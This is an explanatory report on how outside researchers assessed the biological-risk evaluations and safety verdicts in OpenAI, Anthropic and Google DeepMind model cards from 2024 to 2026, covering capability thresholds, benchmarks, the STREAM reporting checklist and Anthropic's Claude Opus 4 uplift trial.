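# Outside analyses of how frontier AI developers reported biological-risk evaluations, 2024 to 2026

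## How a biology test score becomes a safety verdict

AI developers test their most capable new models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the tests are sets of questions about laboratory biology, which the model answers and software grades. In others, experts question the model at length, or researchers compare people using the model with people using only the internet. The developer publishes the results in a model card (also called a system card or model report). The card also gives a verdict on whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

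Between 2024 and 2026, a few outside researchers read the model cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked whether the published results supported the safety verdicts. They mostly objected to how developers inferred, from a percentage on a test, what someone with little training could do with the model's help. Most of their criticism concerned verdicts that a model had not yet reached the developer's threshold for dangerous capability.

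### What hangs on the verdict

The thresholds come from frontier safety policies, which companies adopt to keep the risks of their models at a level they consider acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such a policy. Under these policies, the developer itself sets the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it.

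OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels of danger for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A "low" model is about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. A "medium" model gives meaningfully better help to experts who want to make a known weapon. A "high" model gives that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enables an expert to develop a novel threat. "Critical" covers worse cases, such as a model that could help anybody. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or below with its safeguards in place. The company said in the same document that the levels were speculative and would change.

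The line between "medium" and "high" therefore mattered most in practice. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models to reason at length before answering, and rated both "medium" for biology in their system card (OpenAI, 2024). The company wrote that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because that "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". A "high" rating would have delayed the release until safeguards had lowered the risk, whereas "medium" required nothing special. The release therefore depended on a claim about what the models could not do, which is hard to establish by testing.

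A committee inside OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, decided the rating by judgment rather than by formula. OpenAI's staff had chosen "indicators", test results matched in advance to levels of risk, and the group looked further whenever a score met or approached one. Readers outside the company can usually see this process only through the card. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to publishing, for each major release, the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons, but lets it redact or summarise them. Anthropic issues a card with every new model. Since its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic has also planned a wider assessment every three to six months that covers its safeguards and all its models. That assessment also relies heavily on the cards for what the models can do.

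### The thresholds since 2023

OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, saying they had played no operational part, and kept High and Critical. A model now reaches High in biology if it gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. A 2025 baseline would include earlier chatbots, so each new generation could appear to add little. OpenAI also removed the 2023 wording about experts and novel threats from High. Experts now appear only under Critical, which requires a highly dangerous biological agent. OpenAI did not specify how many novices would have to succeed, so the threshold could mean one in ten thousand or most of them.

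Two months later OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of some successors to the o3 model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described another rewrite of the framework under way in August 2026, this time after a model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

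Anthropic at first tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines as sets of technical and operational measures. One of these levels, ASL-3, adds tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous biological content in real time. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the step as a precaution. The company had not shown that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop biological weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule this out. OpenAI's verdict on o1, by contrast, was that the model could not provide such help.

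In 2026 Anthropic divided the danger into two categories. The first, as worded in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, covers weapons that already exist. A model crosses this threshold, which Anthropic's cards label CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party rendering of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that this model had likely crossed CB-1.

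Only CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, is still in dispute. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons now require. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, the team could take a weapon from design to use without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company terms, traces this wording to version 3.3, from May 2026. The wording replaced a description built around help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but replacing a specialist does seem to require more than assisting a team, which would make the threshold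 harder to reach. The bar for harm, however, is lower in the July policy, which describes consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, than in the February Risk Report, which described damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as a point at which a model may pose severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included biosecurity among its domains, and the biosecurity level has concerned models that could help actors with limited resources. The company relies on "early-warning evaluations" (Google DeepMind, 2025), followed by a broader assessment. Version 3.1 of the framework, released in April 2026, added a tier of Tracked Capability Levels in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2026). A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new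 tier but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

The three companies' thresholds are similar but not identical. OpenAI's High threshold concerns the creation of a known threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 adds deployment and a catastrophic scale. The same model, with the same scores, could in principle meet one of these two thresholds and not the other.

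### The kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring method. It costs little to run, so a developer can repeat it on every model and compare generations. OpenAI builds its process on these automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one beforehand. It uses more expensive work, which it calls deep dives, to check the results. If no score crosses its threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude from the benchmarks alone that the model is below High and ask for no further evidence.

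In red-teaming, experts probe a model without a fixed script for dangerous help it can give. For the o1 card, six biologists worked through long questions about biological threats over a week, questioning a version of o1-preview that had no safety training as they went. OpenAI also had 44 biologists, who did not pose the questions themselves, compare the models' written answers with those of human experts. Experts can judge things that a multiple-choice test cannot measure, such as whether an explanation is clear enough to follow. The results depend heavily on who the experts are and how hard they try.

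An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than with ordinary resources. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. This comes closer to the question in the thresholds because it tests people using a model, but the participants still produce only a written plan.

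In a wet-lab study, people carry out real laboratory work with harmless materials, so it tests the hand skills that OpenAI's verdict on o1 depended on. Such studies are slow, and OpenAI was still developing one with Los Alamos National Laboratory when it released o1-preview. In the meantime, it used two benchmarks as an early indicator. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight participants and basic protocols. It saw no evidence of uplift, but the group with only the internet also did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. Eight participants are too few to show almost anything about the size of any effect. Anthropic tentatively concluded that tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down, may be less of an obstacle than many had supposed.

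Five benchmarks come up again and again in the cards and in the criticism of them.

- ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. Its multiple-choice questions present a standard laboratory procedure with an error put in or a detail taken out, and the model has to work out what would put it right.
- Cloning Scenarios, also from LAB-Bench, consists of multi-step puzzles about cutting, copying and joining pieces of DNA. FutureHouse built it to see whether models could assist professional biologists, who typically need special software and 10 to 60 minutes for each question.
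- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the nonprofit SecureBio, covers problems that arise in practical laboratory work with viruses. Its human baseline comes from scientists who answered questions within their own speciality.
- WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that its makers regard as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. OpenAI ran the biology and chemistry parts on the o1 models but left the results out of the card.
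- The Gryphon questions are a private multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI says that to answer them a person must know people in the field, track down the scientists behind a paper, or have tried the procedure.

### The rule-out argument

None of these tests measures the harm itself, and nobody would run one that did. To argue that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon, a developer has to rely on the model's results on easier tasks. If the model cannot answer questions about simple laboratory procedures, it can hardly coach a beginner through difficult ones. A test used this way is called a rule-out test.

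Luca Righetti, a researcher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used this logic in 2024 to examine the o1-preview system card. He reduced the logic to two questions: whether the test is clearly easier than causing the real harm, and whether the model clearly fails it. A below-threshold verdict that rests on such tests needs a yes to both.

Righetti's review of the three multiple-choice tests behind the claim about laboratory skills shows that the meaning of a failing score depends on the test's difficulty. He thought ProtocolQA was easy compared with real bench work, partly because it offers answers to choose from, so a clear failure there would be solid evidence that a model lacks those skills. The Gryphon questions looked harder, but he could not say how hard because neither OpenAI nor Gryphon had published an example. A clear failure on them might still be decent evidence. He judged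 Cloning Scenarios a poor fit because its puzzles are deliberately tricky, while the work behind some threats may be simpler and other threats involve no cloning at all. A model could fail that test and still be useful to a novice. After reviewing the scores too, Righetti wrote that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of "high", and he was not sure that OpenAI could either.

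The reasoning has a lopsidedness that is easiest to see in numbers. The following are invented. Suppose that, before any test, there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous in the sense of the threshold. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 95% chance of passing the test, that is, of scoring well, and that a harmless model has a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 such models:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
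|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Share that is dangerous | 190 of 590, about 32% | 10 of 410, about 2.4% | 20% |

Failing the test is strong evidence that a model is safe, but passing is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. If a model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops from 20% to about 2.5%. If it passes, the probability rises only to about 32%, because so many harmless models also pass.

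A fail is reassuring only because we assumed that 95% of dangerous models would pass, an assumption that is reasonable when the test is "clearly easier than the real harm". Suppose instead that a harder test is passed by only 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones (again, invented figures). A fail now leaves a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, four times the chance after failing the easier test, while a pass raises it to 60%. On Righetti's reading, Cloning Scenarios is closer to this harder test. Combining several tests may not fully solve the problem, since a model that fails one multiple-choice biology test for an irrelevant reason, such as a badly worded prompt, may fail the next for the same reason.

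The table also limits what a critic can claim. A pass on a rule-out test means that the test gave no reassurance, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. In the example, two in three models that pass are harmless. A developer might also start from a prior much lower than 20%, on the ground that weapons are hard to make for reasons unrelated to chatbots. With a prior of 2% and the same easy test, a pass raises the probability that the model is dangerous to under 4%, and a release could still look reasonable. But that verdict would rest on the developer's prior opinion, with no support from the test. OpenAI does say that its determinations reflect judgement on all the available evidence. That answers the charge that it takes verdicts directly from benchmarks, but readers then need to know what the other evidence was.

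It can also be hard to tell whether a model "clearly fails", because a benchmark returns a percentage. A score of 60% might be poor or better than most professionals manage, and readers can't tell which without a human baseline, the score of people on the same test. A low score might also reflect limited elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full ability. If they gave the model one attempt and no tools, it may have failed a test that a patient user could get it through. OpenAI accepts this in principle and treats the ability shown in any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

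### The critics and their interests

Righetti's analysis appeared in 2024, soon after the o1-preview release. In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer who follows AI companies' safety practices, and the research institute Epoch AI each examined several developers' biology evaluations. The same year, researchers published STREAM, a checklist of what a model card should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmark tests. The 2026 reviews came from MCNAIR, SecureBio and CAISS, a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula. By then, the verdicts under review relied more on expert opinion than on benchmark scores.

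Some of these critics have a stake in the tests. Righetti disclosed that Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, had funded LAB-Bench. This does not seem to have made him less critical, since he described one of the two LAB-Bench tests as a doubtful guide to the risk. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make his analysis possible, and said other companies did not.

SecureBio's interests are more complicated. In *SecureBio AI*, the group's review of its own year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report that it licenses its evaluations to several leading developers, tests models for them before release and has supplied material for filtering their training data. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its work in model cards or risk policies. It holds a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which also backed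 LAB-Bench. SecureBio benefits when developers come to see demanding private tests as necessary, which gives it a reason to be severe about the tests. But the companies whose verdicts it reviews are also its customers, so it has a reason to be tactful about them. Mueller and Donoughe are cautious on the question that would matter most to the group's business, writing that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk is still open.

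## What the model cards leave out, counted against a checklist

To check a developer's conclusion that a model falls below a risk threshold, a reader needs to know how hard the tests were, how the developer ran the model, how well people did on the same questions and what score would have raised concern. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) provides a checklist of such details for the chemical and biological benchmarks in model cards. Two months later, three of its eight authors used it to grade one model card from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On seven points, none of the companies earned any credit, and on the points where at least one did well, the others often did not.

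### How STREAM works

McCaslin and colleagues modeled their checklist on reporting standards in fields such as medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines set out what researchers must include when they report a clinical trial. They started from Righetti's 2024 checklist for reading reports of CBRN tests. The three lead authors extended it separately, merged their drafts and sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. The team changed or removed any criterion that these experts thought might force a company to publish something sensitive. Five people then tested a near-final version on two real model cards.

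Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would show the ability to be present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key and, for written answers, who or what graded them and how reliably |
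| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the steps taken to bring out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their statistical uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people scored and under what conditions, or the reason for having no human comparison and what takes its place |
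| Interpretation | 5 | The verdict and the evidence for it, what would have changed it, expected progress in the near future, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any disagreements |

Each criterion lists minimum details and further details. A developer earns half a point for reporting all the minimum details and a full point for also reporting all or most of the further ones. For a human baseline, the minimum is the number of people and their qualifications, and full credit also requires explaining how the developer recruited them.

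Some of the minimums are demanding. For elicitation, a developer has to describe the prompts, how it sampled the model's answers, any tools the model had and any scaffolding (software built around a model to help it carry out a task). A card that covers only three of the four gets no credit for elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every item.

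Developers get credit only for what appears in the model card itself. If a benchmark's makers published human scores in their own paper and the developer did not repeat them in the card, the developer gets no credit for them. This makes the cards look less informative than the public record as a whole. The stated reason for the rule is that readers should find the evidence in one place, because they may otherwise miss an important detail.

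A few of the details, such as how testers got round a model's safeguards, could help an attacker. A developer can leave these out without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that body in the card. The institute might confirm that the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities. Readers still can't check the details, but they no longer have to rely on the developer's word alone.

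STREAM grades reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could earn full marks for a poor test by describing its faults openly. For example, a developer that used a model to grade written answers, and never checked those grades against a human expert's, can still earn the full point by briefly explaining why. A careful test with a thin write-up will score badly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades directly to judge whether a model is safe. A low grade means outsiders lack the information to check the developer's conclusion, which may still be correct.

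### Three cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out between April and June 2025. All three cards predate STREAM, so no company could have written its card to fit the checklist. The results describe the better end of the industry, because these cards were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no card for their leading models, or had written too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

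For most tests, two authors graded the card independently and wrote down their reasons. Only one made the first assessment of the Gemini card, because time was short. All three then reviewed every grade together, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent each company's safety team a summary of its grades, invited objections and considered these before finalising the results. An appendix records the details.

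Reed and colleagues first looked for the best grade that any test in any card had earned on each criterion. That grade was full credit on eight of the 23 criteria, partial credit on eight, and no credit on seven. A card that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore fall short of full credit on 15.

The real cards did much less well, as the figures for single tests show.

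| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (highest count in the card) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and WMDP (joint highest count in the card) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

All three companies ran a version of VCT, the virology test from SecureBio, and each left out something that another had included. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, which show how far a score might vary by chance, but it omitted the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Reed and colleagues call gaps of this sort "low hanging fruit". A developer could close some of them by copying a line or two from the benchmark's original paper, such as the number of questions.

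The study has 23 criteria where the checklist has 28. Its main text does not explain the difference, which is probably because some criteria are alternatives. Three criteria apply if people grade the answers, and a different three apply if a model does. Three apply to a test with a human baseline, and two others apply to a test without one. At most 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria can therefore apply to a single test. Neither set of grading criteria applies to a multiple-choice test, which removes another three. The possible totals are then 19, 20, 22 and 23, the same four that appear in the table.

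Two of the totals seem to be attached to the wrong tests. ProtocolQA has a total of 20, which fits a multiple-choice test, but OpenAI had changed it to require written answers. LAB-Bench is multiple choice but has a total of 23, which fits written answers. If the totals are swapped, so are the shares of 55% and 48%. The broader finding would still hold, since OpenAI and Anthropic would each have met about half the criteria on these tests.

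### Gaps in all three cards

Among the seven criteria that no card met, Reed and colleagues single out three.

No company printed an example question. Without one, readers have little idea how hard a test is, as Righetti had found with the Gryphon questions. The problem is worst for private tests, such as Anthropic's set of questions on biological weapons, because readers cannot find the questions elsewhere.

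Developers have two plausible reasons for withholding test questions. A question might contain dangerous information, and later models might train on a published question and then answer it from memory. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in an earlier publication, and that publishing one example reveals very little of a test. This seems right for most tests, though some questions may be hard because of the same details that make them dangerous.

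No company gave a full account of elicitation either. Most cards included some basic information, but not enough to earn even partial credit. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a low score reflected the model's limits or weak elicitation. Here too, the companies may have said little because the details might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies with such concerns publish what they can and let an independent body see the rest.

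The third omission bears most directly on the verdicts. No card set out what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a slightly higher score would have changed the verdict, or whether the developer would have reached the same one whatever the tests showed. STREAM's authors illustrate what they want with an invented company. Before testing, it tells the British and American AI institutes that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of these five things happen:

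- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices who use it do better by at least 30 percentage points.
- Attempts by testers to get past its safeguards succeed at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing finds a major increase in the threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that a safe release needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing part of this. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to share them more publicly. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how the results would combine into an overall conclusion. Both still scored zero because neither met the criterion's minimum, which is to state what evidence could have significantly changed that conclusion.

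Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons for having its staff weigh all the evidence together in a way no formula captures. They ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a much higher risk than expected, which the company could revise if it learned something new. A company that can't name any such set in advance has a weak claim that its tests could have changed its mind.

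### Limits of the count

Reed and colleagues examined three model cards from one season, and they caution that these may not represent the companies, the industry or current practice. Their overall impression was that reporting had become more detailed. They covered only benchmarks, because the first version of STREAM does not extend to red-teaming or uplift trials. This excludes some of the evidence companies relied on, including a controlled trial on planning and acquiring biological weapons, reported in the Claude 4 card.

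Reed and colleagues also say that reasonable people could apply the same rubric and disagree with some of their grades. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the main text of their study doesn't report how well their two analysts agreed, although STREAM requires developers who use human graders to report this. All three graders had also helped write the checklist, so they understood it well but also had an interest in showing that it was useful. The companies' chance to object is some protection against mistakes.

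The totals can also mislead because every criterion has the same weight. A developer gets the same credit for reporting the number of questions in a test as for explaining what would have changed its verdict, though the explanation is far more important to anyone checking a safety claim. A card that meets 11 of 20 criteria does not necessarily give readers half of what they need, so the list of criteria that no developer met is probably more informative than the totals.

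### Other reporting standards

STREAM barely covers who carried out a test and on what terms. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed that evaluators of any AI system report their expertise and background, their access to the model, how they were chosen and who paid them, along with the evaluation's scope, methods and any outside review. They graded 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, scoring each feature from 0 to 2. The average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), poorly on access and resources (0.35), and worst on how evaluators were selected and paid (0.15).

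Outside evaluators also left out information. For o1, Staufer and colleagues gave OpenAI's card an average score of 0.89, METR's report 0.78 and the British AI Safety Institute's report 1.25. Four documents from Google DeepMind ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so practice varied as much within one company as between organisations. Like STREAM, this scheme grades only the reporting, so an evaluator with no review process could earn the top score for review by admitting and justifying the lack of one.

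Governments have begun to publish similar advice. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose and the setting it is meant to inform, and document their metrics, data and procedures.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built software that automatically gathers published results and flags missing information. They doubted that people would fill in another form by hand, because such documentation has rarely caught on. By June 2026 the software covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with no special focus on biology. For 96.5% of the results, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, usually the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. In 180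 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' results included none of these settings, and the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average.

These figures suggest that the elicitation gap in the biology sections is part of a much wider pattern. They are rougher than the STREAM grades, though, because nobody read each source carefully. The database that the software uses might lack a setting that a company's card reports.

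Ghosh and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. Partly for this reason, they give no letter grades or pass marks, but they concede that they cannot fully prevent the misreading. STREAM seems more open to this misreading because it awards points. A company could run a weak test, describe it fully and advertise a perfect score, and a reader would have to examine the test itself to see the problem.

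## Private tests and uplift trials that readers cannot inspect

A reader who doubts a score on a public benchmark can look at the questions. Ho and Berg (2025) did this in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, their review for Epoch AI of eight developers' biological tests. They pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version of the faulty procedures in ProtocolQA. Others can answer a criticism this specific, but nobody outside a company can make one about a private test, because they have only the company's description of it.

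Much of the evidence is private. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the cards they read. Most of the rest was red-teaming, uplift trials and questions that people graded by hand. They found so little detail about these that they could do "little more than take what the labs say on trust".

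Both main examples below come from Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models, partly because Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors. It described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and gave thresholds for many of them, while OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini described four evaluations. Ho and Berg found no clear risk thresholds for individual tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so critics had none to dispute.

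### Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience wrote the "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Anthropic says they test specialist knowledge about biological weapons, including specific steps in making one. In summer 2024, three groups answered them: novices with science or engineering degrees, an intermediate group with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with PhDs in that field. Outside experts graded the models' answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question.

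The result counts the questions on which the model did at least as well as the experts, not the share it answered correctly. Anthropic set the threshold at more than 80% of the questions, or 27 of 33. Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 17. Two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, each scored 18.

Reed and colleagues used this test as a case study of what a reader cannot learn from such a description. They could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or for reasoning and planning, whether the questions were open-ended or precise with clear criteria for success, or whether a good answer was a general summary or a detailed technical one.

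Each of these would change what a score of 17 out of 33 means. If the questions mostly ask for facts, a low score is fairly reassuring, because a model that lacks the facts can hardly plan with them. A high score might mean the model provides little more than a search engine could. If the questions ask for whole plans, a high score would be worrying, but a model could score badly and still help a novice with single steps. The format also matters, because graders will disagree more about open-ended answers. Anthropic blames human grading for the test's "low scoring reliability", which suggests at least some questions leave room for judgment.

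That unreliability weakens the test as evidence in either direction. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on several other biological evaluations in the same card, but scored one question lower on this test. The test may cover something the newer model had not improved at, or the difference may be noise. Because the questions and rubrics are private, outsiders have no good way to tell which.

### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

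The most important private test in the card is probably the two-day trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without Claude's help. Such trials are rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six. Ho and Berg mention older trials with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.

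Anthropic recruited participants through outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and put 8 to 10 people in each group. Everyone could use any software but received no hints about which tools would help. The groups with Claude could also use its extended reasoning and its research tool. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
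| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic calls the multiple "total uplift" and gives two thresholds for it. At 2.8× or less, the risk would stay acceptable. At 5× or more, or at a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, the model would create significant additional risk. These figures came from the company's own threat analysis, which the card does not reproduce. Anthropic concedes that a written plan is a much weaker proxy for a real attempt, which also depends on materials, practical skill and persistence, but says it kept a similar threshold to be conservative. That is reasonable if a model helps more on paper than in a laboratory, because the trial would then reach the threshold before the model gave that much help in practice. However, Anthropic also says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

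Opus 4 scored 2.53×, below the lower threshold of 2.8×. Anthropic judged the score too close to the threshold to rule out dangerous capability, and applied its stronger safeguards. It judged Sonnet 4 to be below the bar for those safeguards.

The small groups give some support to this caution about Opus 4, but how much depends on what "±" means, which the text of the card does not explain. If each group had nine people and ±13% is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), a rough 95% range for the multiple is 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 is then clearly below 2.8×, while Opus 4 could be on either side. If the ± figures are instead 95% margins of error around the averages, the ranges widen to about 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4 and 1 to 3 for Sonnet 4, and the trial no longer shows whether even Sonnet 4 is below 2.8×.

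It is also hard to tell from the card what a score of 63% represents. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, had at least one "critical failure", so apparently nobody produced a plan that would have worked as written. This could be a strong reason to doubt the danger, or a weak one if the failures were easy to fix. The score also depends on the rubric, which Deloitte had updated since the previous round of testing. Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53× under the new version, but Anthropic does not give the old figure in the card, so readers can't see how much the update changed the result.

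### Epoch AI's objection to the fivefold threshold

Ho and Berg multiplied the internet-only score of 25% by the upper threshold of five times. By this calculation, a group using a model would need to score 125% before Anthropic's figures indicated significant additional risk. This would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the card gives neither the range nor the rubric that readers would need to work it out.

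If 100% is the maximum, the highest possible multiple depends entirely on how well people do without the model.

| Internet-only score | Score needed for 2.8× | Score needed for 5× | Highest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 10× |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 5× |
| 25% (as in the trial) | 70% | 125% | 4× |
| 40% | 112% | 200% | 2.5× |

A model that enabled everyone to write a perfect plan would have reached only 4× the actual control group's score, below the upper threshold. If the control group had scored 40%, no model could have exceeded even the lower threshold. A developer that used these multiples as fixed limits could therefore find a model acceptable merely because the participants were good at searching the internet.

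The alternative threshold, a raw uplift of 0.8, does not solve the problem. Anthropic does not define "raw uplift" in its account of the trial. The simplest reading is the assisted score minus the internet-only score, which even with perfect plans would be only 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic might instead have divided that difference by the assisted score. The maximum is again 0.75, and a threshold of 0.8 is then equivalent to 5×, because (A − C)/A is at least 0.8 only when the assisted score A is at least five times the internet-only score C. On either definition, the threshold can be reached only if the internet-only group scores 20% or less.

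There may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic could have chosen the thresholds before it knew the control score, expecting people with only the internet to do worse. The 25% is uncertain enough that the true average for such people might well be below 20%. Scores might also go above 100%, for example if the rubric awards extra credit. Anthropic could have explained any of these in a sentence.

The objection does little to undermine the decisions Anthropic made. The company's verdicts depended on the lower threshold, which corresponds to a score of 70% and makes sense on a scale of 0 to 100. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 even though the model reached neither threshold, and Ho and Berg themselves thought this was largely justified. The odd upper threshold would matter more for a later model. If Anthropic applied it literally, even a model with a perfect score would fall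 between the two thresholds, and Anthropic would not find that it posed significant additional risk.

### Whether the thresholds are absurd

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that Anthropic mentions thresholds for many tests but mostly does not explain what they mean or which tests its verdict depends on. He called the thresholds for the uplift trial and the knowledge questions "absurd". He did not argue for that description in the post, and a footnote referred readers to his website, AI Safety Claims Analysis.

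If scores in the uplift trial cannot exceed 100%, the arithmetic above is enough to justify the criticism of the 5× threshold. That criticism does not apply to 2.8×, which is possible to reach, though it might be too high or too low.

The case against the 27-question threshold rests on what it would demand of an expert. Imagine a model exactly as good as the experts, equally likely to beat them or lose to them on each question. It would win 16 or 17 of the 33 on average, which is about what both Claude 4 models scored. If there were no ties and the questions were independent, it would reach 27 only about once in 6,000 attempts. Ties would help, because the threshold counts questions on which the model matches the experts, but they would have to occur on nearly two-thirds of the questions before such a model reached 27 on average. (Anthropic reports the 17 as questions the models answered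 "better than experts", so it is not even clear that ties are in the total.)

The threshold of 27 looks too high for a rule-out test. At this level, Anthropic was concerned about significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Constant access to someone with a relevant PhD would plausibly be significant help, but a model equal to that person would almost always score below the threshold. A score under 27 is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless.

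Anthropic could answer that making a weapon requires several specialities, so a useful adviser must be good at nearly all of them, not just match one expert on average. Whether this answer works depends on how the 33 questions are spread across the steps and whether the expert score is the group's average or its best, which the card does not specify.

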